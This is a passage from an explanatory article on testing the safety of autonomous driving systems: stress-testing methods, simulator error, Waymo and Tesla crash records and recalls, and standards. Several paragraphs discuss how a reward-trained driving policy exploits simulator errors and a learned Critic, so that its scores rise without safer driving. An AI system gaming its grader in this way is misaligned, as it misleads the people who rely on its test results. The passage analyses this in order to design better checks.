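Testers can also use reinforcement learning to make the car fail. In adaptive stress testing (Lee, *Adaptive Stress Testing*, 2018), an algorithm controls the car's surroundings, for example a pedestrian's movements or the errors in a sensor. Its reward is higher for likely disturbances and much lower if the run ends without a failure, so it learns the most probable way for the car to fail. The method doesn't need access to the tested system's internals. Researchers first applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system.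 *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning discovered more likely failures than an older tree-search method, with less computation.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes the car could not have avoided, and to find the same type repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by adding knowledge about driving to the search. Repetition does little harm when the aim is to find one bug, but an estimate of the crash rate can be wrong if the search misses other kinds of failure. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) argues that an efficient estimate usually has to cover several kinds of failure at once.

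Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed the estimation problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by training the surrounding traffic to test the car. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because a crash is possible in so few moments of driving that the useful signal was lost among the rest. The team therefore trained only on the critical moments, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3% of the time steps.

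The trained traffic behaves normally most of the time. At critical moments, a network sets the probability that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes a hostile move, such as a sudden cut-in. These interventions have to be rare because a scene's weight is the product of the ratios p/q for every action in it. If the search made an action twice as likely at each of 100 steps, the weight would be about 10⁻³⁰, and weights that vary this much would make the estimate unreliable.

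The speed-up is the number of tests in ordinary simulated traffic divided by the number in the trained traffic, for an estimate within 30% at 90% confidence:

| Length of each test drive | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 4 km, two lanes | 29 million | 13,000 | 2,200 |
| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

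In the 400-metre tests, the car crashed in 0.32% of drives in the trained traffic. About 9,400 tests would have been enough if all the crashes had carried equal weight, so the uneven weights raised the number needed roughly tenfold. The speed-up is smaller for 25 km drives, about the length of an average American commute, where more than nine-tenths of the drives had at least one critical moment.

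In one variant, the team collected training data with the same traffic policy that it was training, and the finished test underestimated the crash rate. The team could detect the error only because it had also simulated 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. Few testers could run that many simulations, and those who could would not need the faster method.

The team then drove a real car running Autoware on two test tracks among virtual vehicles. The estimates settled after 156 and 117 tests, about 100,000 times fewer than testing in ordinary traffic would have required. But an estimate from 117 tests includes only the kinds of crash that happened in those tests. Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but not weather or other conditions.

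### Whole-traffic tests in 2025 and 2026

Recorded traffic contains too few human errors for this approach to produce realistic crashes, a problem the Michigan group's newer work addresses. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, each vehicle has a small probability of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. The team adjusted the probabilities of the different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembled the mix in crash records.

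In this traffic, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. This is the most direct published comparison between a simulator and the road in this line of work. The close match is weaker evidence because the team had tuned the error rates to crash statistics beforehand. The comparison also covers only human drivers, so it doesn't directly measure how an automated car would do.

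Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated town in a more hostile version of this traffic. After reweighting, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) reports an earlier test in the same simulator that gave 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The earlier test used a lower human rate, 1.86 per million miles, which explains more of the difference between the ratios than the change in Autoware's own rate does.

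The tests exposed other faults besides the roundabout error, which Autoware's developers fixed. The car stopped in the middle of a junction to yield to a vehicle facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights. It also kept going when aggressive drivers forced their way into a roundabout, since it had the right of way. The car had perfect information about surrounding objects in these tests, so the crash rate leaves out perception errors. Autoware's planner is neither a cloned nor a reward-trained policy, so the result is evidence about the testing method, not about either way of training.

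### The Reference Driver

Finding a crash in simulation does not prove that the car drove badly, since some crashes are unavoidable. One way to check is to put a model of a competent human driver in the car's place and see whether the model crashes too. Waymo and Delft University of Technology have built such a model, the Reference Driver (ReD), described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026).

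The theory behind it, active inference, holds that people act to avoid surprise, where surprise includes outcomes they don't want as well as those they don't expect. The model applies this in several steps:

- It judges another vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast the image grows. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, as it does for people.
- It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle. At first it favours paths that obey the rules of the road, and it drops this assumption once the other driver breaks them.
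- Surprise builds up as its current plan looks worse. Only when the total passes a threshold does it choose a new plan.
- The new plan balances avoiding a collision against keeping its speed, staying in its lane and not braking or steering too harshly. It considers a limited number of plans, and moving the foot between pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

In one run, two cars travelled at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the front car braked hard. The model driving the rear car took 0.6 seconds to detect the braking, 0.6 seconds to build up surprise, and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, so the rear car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

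Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a braking lead car and an oncoming car that strays across the centre line. They then tested it without further tuning on a third, in which a car turns right on red into the driver's path. The model's typical reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of participants in a Canadian simulator study. The model also crashed in situations where most people crashed. When an oncoming car headed for it at a moderate angle, it collided in 82% of runs. Letting it consider ten times as many plans reduced the collision rate to 52%, which suggests limited planning time is part of why people crash there.

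Waymo (2026) uses ReD as a benchmark for its own car and presents it as a model of a careful, competent driver. Because ReD runs automatically, a company could apply it to thousands of scenes, including those found by a search. If the car has a crash that ReD avoids, that is a clear fault in the car. There is less reason to blame the car when ReD crashes too, though the 82% figure shows that the benchmark can be easy to meet. ReD also reproduces the reactions of the study participants, who were not selected for being especially careful.

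ReD succeeds an earlier model called NIEON, which represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) compares Waymo's car with NIEON in reconstructions of fatal collisions. The study measures how well the car avoids a collision once a conflict has begun, but not how well it stays out of conflicts. A car that often got into conflicts but braked very well could therefore do well in the study. Waymo says that ReD can also model a driver who anticipates trouble, but in the three published situations the other vehicle always starts the conflict.

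That other vehicle also follows a fixed course and never reacts, so ReD has not been shown to negotiate a junction the way people do. The published version covers British and North American driving habits but does not model fog, darkness or pedestrians stepping out from the side. Four of the seven researchers work at Waymo, which has an interest in the benchmark. The company has released the research code for non-commercial use, so others can test the model independently.

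### Errors in the simulated world

Importance sampling corrects for how the search's scenes differ from ordinary simulated traffic, but not for how simulated traffic differs from real traffic. If real drivers fail to yield twice as often as simulated ones, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be about half the true rate, however many scenes the testers run.

Each way of simulating other road users introduces its own error. Traffic models trained on recordings respond more naturally than replayed vehicles or Intelligent Driver Model cars, but the recordings contain almost no emergencies. Schumann and colleagues put one such model, ADAPT, in the path of the oncoming car and found that it did not behave as people did. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make up for the missing emergencies by looking up real crashes that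 resemble the current scene and using them to guide the simulated drivers.

For a policy that drives from sensor data, the simulator also has to produce the images. Reconstructions made from recordings break down when the car goes somewhere the original vehicle did not. Waymo (2026) presented a different approach, the Waymo World Model. It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large collection of videos, to produce matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change what the car does in a recorded drive, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe the weather, time of day or a whole new scene in words. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with lidar. A lighter version runs longer scenes, such as squeezing past oncoming traffic in a narrow street.

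Waymo's examples of generated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, an elephant, and a lorry facing the wrong way. Testing in such scenes can reveal that a car responds badly to an elephant, but it cannot contribute to a crash rate, because the model does not estimate how often elephants appear on the road. The generated lidar data also may not match what the sensor would record from a real elephant, and few such recordings exist for comparison.

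The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, so it could provide strong evidence by publishing the rates its simulator predicted for each type of crash next to the rates its cars then had on the road. Liu and colleagues' track tests are a small step in this direction. A real car running Autoware had the same general kinds of crashes as in simulation, but the traffic was still virtual and the car received the positions of other vehicles directly.

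### Testing a policy in the simulator that trained it

Simulator errors affect a reward-trained policy more than a clone, because reinforcement learning exploits the errors that raise the reward. Suppose a car has 100 ways through a junction, each with a true crash risk of 1%, and the simulator misjudges each risk by a random amount, typically 0.3 percentage points. A clone picks whichever way people use, regardless of the simulator, so on average its simulated risk is about right. Reinforcement learning picks the way with the lowest simulated risk, which will be around 0.25%. A test in the same simulator will show that crash rate, although the true rate is 1%.

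More tests do not help when the simulator is wrong, because every test repeats the same error. Searching for failures in the same simulator does not help much either. For example, the self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues collided far more often among Intelligent Driver Model cars than among copies of itself. The Tartu researchers likewise noticed that their policy was detouring around red lights when they tested it in CARLA.

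Closed-loop imitation has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it also trains the policy in a simulator. A policy that learns to return to a recorded path can exploit unrealistic steering or tyres, but its training does not reward manoeuvres that only look safe.

A learned judge can also miss failures. Waymo's Critic reviews the millions of miles that its cars drive each week, along with tens of billions of simulated miles, for breaches of safety and traffic law and for uncomfortable driving. Waymo argues that without a strong Critic, its driving system would risk "grading its own homework". A separate model is better than none, but Waymo has also said that the Critic judges driving during reinforcement learning. If the same Critic grades the finished policy, training has already favoured whatever the Critic fails to detect. A rising score could mean that the policy drives better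 or only that it has become better at satisfying the Critic.

Waymo could distinguish between these explanations by using a second critic not used in training, or by having people review a random sample of the drives that the Critic approved. Reviewing only the drives it flagged would not reveal the faults it missed. If reviewers found no faults in 1,000 randomly chosen approved drives, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all approved drives contain faults. Waymo has not published such a check.

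### Different tests for clones and reward-trained policies

A test of a clone should concentrate on situations that are missing from its recordings. Testers can start the car half a metre off its path or at a slight angle, let it drive for many minutes without a reset, and remove cues such as its own recent motion. A clone trained on real camera images may drive worse in a simulator because the rendered images look unfamiliar, so its simulated failure rate can be too high. If a reward-trained policy is tested in the simulator where it trained, its failure rate is more likely to be too low.

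For a reward-trained policy, the most useful step is therefore to test in a different simulator, with traffic models and vehicle physics that were not used in training and a separately written set of rules for what counts as a violation. Testers can also watch the drives that earned the highest rewards, since a policy that exploited a loophole would score unusually well.

The search may also need to change with the type of policy being tested. Liu and colleagues' method uses a model of human driving, in place of the car under test, to identify which hostile moves are dangerous. This should work fairly well for a clone, which tends to have trouble in roughly the same situations as a person. A self-play policy may handle a sudden cut-in easily but then stop when it meets a polite driver, and a search based on human weaknesses would be unlikely to test that case. The method still allows some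 moves that the human model does not rate as dangerous, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Policies trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning need both kinds of test. Lee's differential version of adaptive stress testing suits them because it looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. Engineers could use it to compare the policy before and after reinforcement learning and find failures that this stage introduced, then reverse the comparison to find failures that it removed.

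## Road records: what crash data and incidents show

Driving on public roads avoids the errors of a simulator, but serious crashes are so rare that a clean record means little until it is very long. Suppose a car has λ fatal events per mile on average. The chance that it covers n miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that n clean miles leave plausible at 95% confidence:

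$$\lambda_{95} = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

American traffic has about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it matches this rate, a car would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the 275-million-mile figure from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by the research institute RAND Corporation. The study concludes that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries, and that some claims would take hundreds of billions of miles to demonstrate.

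Driverless Future objects to this benchmark because it counts deaths, and one crash can kill several people for reasons that have little to do with the driver. In the national figures it cites, 32,166 fatal crashes killed 35,091 people. Counting fatal crashes instead lowers the human rate by about 8% and raises the required distance to about 300 million miles.

### Software updates

Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that the 3/n rule holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Driverless fleets change often. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks. Each release then drives 32 million miles, and covering that distance without a death rules out only rates above 9.4 deaths per 100 million miles, almost nine times the human rate. Adding miles from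 earlier releases requires assuming that the update did no harm.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows that miles driven with one software release may not reveal faults in a later one. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo explains that some cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its lights were still flashing. The software had judged that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to clear the road. The features that make way for buses were older, but the fault appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend.

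Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It had updated the whole fleet by 17 November 2025, but the problem persisted. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a bus that was picking up children, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations under review happened after the update, according to CNA's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

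Waymo pools all its software releases in its crash statistics because splitting the miles by release would leave too few in each group to detect a difference. It also notes that safety researchers routinely pool data on emergency-braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for judging whether the fleet has been safer than human drivers so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the next release, for which Waymo relies on a separate approval process.

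### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 Waymo estimates for human drivers on comparable roads. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% fewer, at about 3 instead of 58.

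Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, about three deaths would have occurred over that distance.

The reduction varies by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
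| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Crashes at junctions, where a car has to work out who goes first, show one of Waymo's largest improvements over human drivers. Rear-end crashes show the smallest, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The counts include every crash, whoever was at fault, and do not show which car hit the other. If most of the rear-end crashes were people running into a Waymo that had braked, that would suggest the cars are hard to drive behind. Even so, Waymo has about half as many of these crashes per mile as human drivers.

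A growing fleet can have more crashes even as its crash rate falls. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), crashes involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the crash rate per million miles fell.

### How Waymo built the benchmark

Waymo bases its estimate for human drivers on police reports and state mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. The estimate excludes freeways, so the 82% figure covers only city streets. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense areas. Because the mileage data are annual averages, the estimate does not adjust for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night.

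People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower. The result does not depend heavily on the correction. Waymo applies none to crashes in which an airbag inflates, and its rate for those is also 82% lower than the human rate.

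Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so it should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is. The 829,000 km between crashes that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite for American drivers appears to be based on crashes. Based on crashed vehicles, the distance is about 490,000 km.

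Waymo also leaves out crashes that did not touch its cars. If a Waymo brakes oddly and two other cars collide behind it, the crash does not count. Police data omit uninvolved vehicles too, so the comparison is even-handed, but neither source measures how often a driver causes a crash without being in it.

The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people driving old cars. Waymo would like to compare its crash rate with that of unimpaired drivers but has no data on how far they drive. It cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, which found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021.

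Waymo's own staff made most of these choices, and the company benefits from the result. The potential for distortion is limited because the crashes come from federally required reports, and journals have peer-reviewed the method. Waymo also publishes the mileage and the list of crashes so that others can repeat the analysis, although the mileage figures come from the company itself.

The best independent check on Waymo's crash figures is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept only the crashes they judged an ordinary person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers have over the same distance.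 Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the figure Waymo itself reports.

IIHS and Waymo agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found a crash rate 76% below the human one in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco, and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two measures count different crashes and cover different years, and Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is more than three times the one for Phoenix. Waymo's overall advantage is well established, but its size in any one city is uncertain.

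IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because operators of driverless cars must report crashes but not miles driven, and only Waymo publishes its miles.

### Closed lanes, hidden officers and flooded roads

Crash rates leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash, such as Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such entries. Six cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. Waymo says the system failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company took its cars off freeways, changed the software to recognise such zones better and slow down in them, and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

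Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on Waymo's filings, eight cars did so between 1 October and 6 November. In one incident, on 6 November in San Francisco, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving that day, and three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

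On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo from its freeways after the company's cars repeatedly entered construction zones. The department called the entries "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every market. The department will lift the ban only after Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo had already made corrections after incidents in May, before the November incidents occurred (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

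None of the 11 autumn entries caused a collision or an injury, so they do not appear in the injury rate. Fleet errors can also come in clusters. On 18 May seven cars made similar mistakes, and on 5 November three cars entered the same closure. A human driver who misreads a row of cones usually does so alone, but cars in a fleet run much the same software and can make the same mistake. The usual confidence intervals, including Waymo's, treat crashes as independent. If crashes cluster as these entries did, the true uncertainty is larger.

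Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. For the recall over the closed lanes, Waymo's interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways, and it was still working on a permanent fix when it announced the recall.

The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The Waymo stopped at the officer's signal. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors, and when the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind them. The software had not retained the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed the update for this fault on 6 November. A policy that responds mainly to current sensor input would make the same mistake regardless of how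 it was trained.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a different kind of failure. On faster roads, a Waymo could detect a lane that might be too flooded to cross, but only slow down instead of stopping. Better sensors would not have helped, because the car had already detected the hazard and responded too weakly.

### Tesla's supervised system

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is the largest deployment of a driving network trained at least partly by imitation. NHTSA has two major investigations of it open and has not reached a final finding in either.

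NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation that covers about 2.9 million vehicles. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) counts 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports that may relate to such violations. They involve cars that went through red lights, entered lanes for oncoming traffic, or went straight on from a turn-only lane. The complaints do not show whether the cause was the training data, the reward or a failure to detect the light.

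The second investigation is about poor visibility. NHTSA reviewed crashes in which conditions such as glare or airborne dust had degraded the camera images, and found that the system did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before the crash. NHTSA had nine crashes under investigation as of its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). This evidence is more about sensing and driver warnings than about the driving policy.

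Nobody can convert these cases into a crash rate comparable with Waymo's, because a person is supposed to supervise the car, so the record reflects the driver and the system together. An alert driver prevents some of the system's crashes but can also cause one while the system is on. In July 2026, investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden the system in a fatal crash (Campbell 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

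Tesla also operates robotaxis, and in October NHTSA opened a petition about them, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petition rests on three videos from social media and is so far only an allegation.

### Why the records do not settle the comparison

Waymo's low crash rate is the strongest evidence that a driving system which includes reinforcement learning can be safer than human drivers on city streets, but the training method is only one possible reason. Waymo's cars also combine cameras, lidar and radar, use detailed maps prepared in advance, and drive only where and when the company allows.

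Remote workers also help Waymo's cars by answering requests for information in confusing situations. After one of the cars hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, a worker in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries. Waymo's June recall expanded what remote staff can do when a car enters a construction zone, so they may contribute to any later improvement on freeways.

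Recall reports come closest to tracing a fault to its source. The school-bus report identifies the software release and the part of the software that changed, which is enough to connect the fault to prediction of other road users. But it does not show whether the decision to start moving came from a learned policy or an engineer-written rule. Waymo left the field describing the cause blank on both the school-bus and construction-zone forms.

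Even with full access, engineers would struggle to compare training methods by counting crashes. Suppose two releases ran side by side, and one had half the injury-crash rate of the other, 0.335 per million miles instead of 0.67. Each release would have to drive about 70 million miles to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rate were only a quarter lower, each would need about 330 million miles, more than Waymo's whole record. Engineers therefore have to compare events that happen more often, such as hard braking, vetoes by the run-time monitor or entries into closed lanes, and use simulation as well.

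Outsiders could begin to attribute results to training if companies disclosed the following for each release:

- which parts of the software are learned, which are written rules, and which of them determined the car's path in each serious incident;
- the sources of the training data, the terms of the reward function and the weight given to imitation;
- miles and incidents by type of road, with freeways shown separately;
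- how often the monitor overrode the policy, and how often remote staff or a supervising driver stepped in;
- results on a fixed set of scenes before and after the reinforcement learning stage.

The last item would help most in telling the two methods apart, since everything else about the car stays the same. Companies would probably object to publishing their reward functions, but they could share them confidentially with a regulator or auditor. NHTSA already asks for some of this information. In a July 2026 letter, it asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, the software version in each crash, and any comparisons of performance between versions. It also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term the company uses often in its internal documents on performance.

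### Safety cases and standards

US federal regulators do not approve a driving system before it goes on the road. NHTSA acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. Developers usually present their pre-deployment evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In its own safety case, Waymo's top-level claim is that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this claim down by type of hazard, sets criteria for each, and checks simulation, track and road results against them before approving a release. After release, it uses its crash statistics to check that process.

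The autumn incidents show how road evidence can test such an argument. The argument must have included a claim that the June update kept cars out of closed freeway lanes. Eleven entries into closed lanes contradict that claim, even though no one was hurt and the overall crash rate is low. California's condition for lifting the ban in effect requires new evidence on that one claim.

The central requirement of UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is a safety case. The developer must argue that the system is safe, support each step with evidence, consider a long list of possible hazards, and keep the argument up to date after deployment. If the system uses machine learning, the argument must cover that too, including the training data. The standard does not prescribe a technology or a number of test miles.

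ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but is dazzled by the sun. It sorts driving situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely, and it aims to shrink the unsafe groups through analysis and testing. If a car misreads a closed lane, that situation moves from the unknown group to the known group when somebody notices the error. The standard mainly covers what the car does in each situation, however the policy learned to do it.

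ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, comes closest to addressing how engineers trained a policy. It covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles from the choice of method through data collection, training and testing to monitoring on the road. A developer who follows it would have to document much of what an outsider needs for attribution, but would not have to publish it. Its emphasis on data sets suits a cloned policy, whose behaviour comes from recordings. For a reward-trained policy, an equally thorough review would have to examine the simulator, the simulated road users and the reward function.

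The UN's rules focus on the vehicle and its manufacturer. Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with track tests, road tests and reports of incidents after sale. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on the text of a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which takes a similar approach and requires a safety case. An auditor under these rules can ask how the manufacturer developed and validated the software. Neither the UN rules nor the three standards favor imitation learning or reinforcement learning over the other, or limit the use of either.
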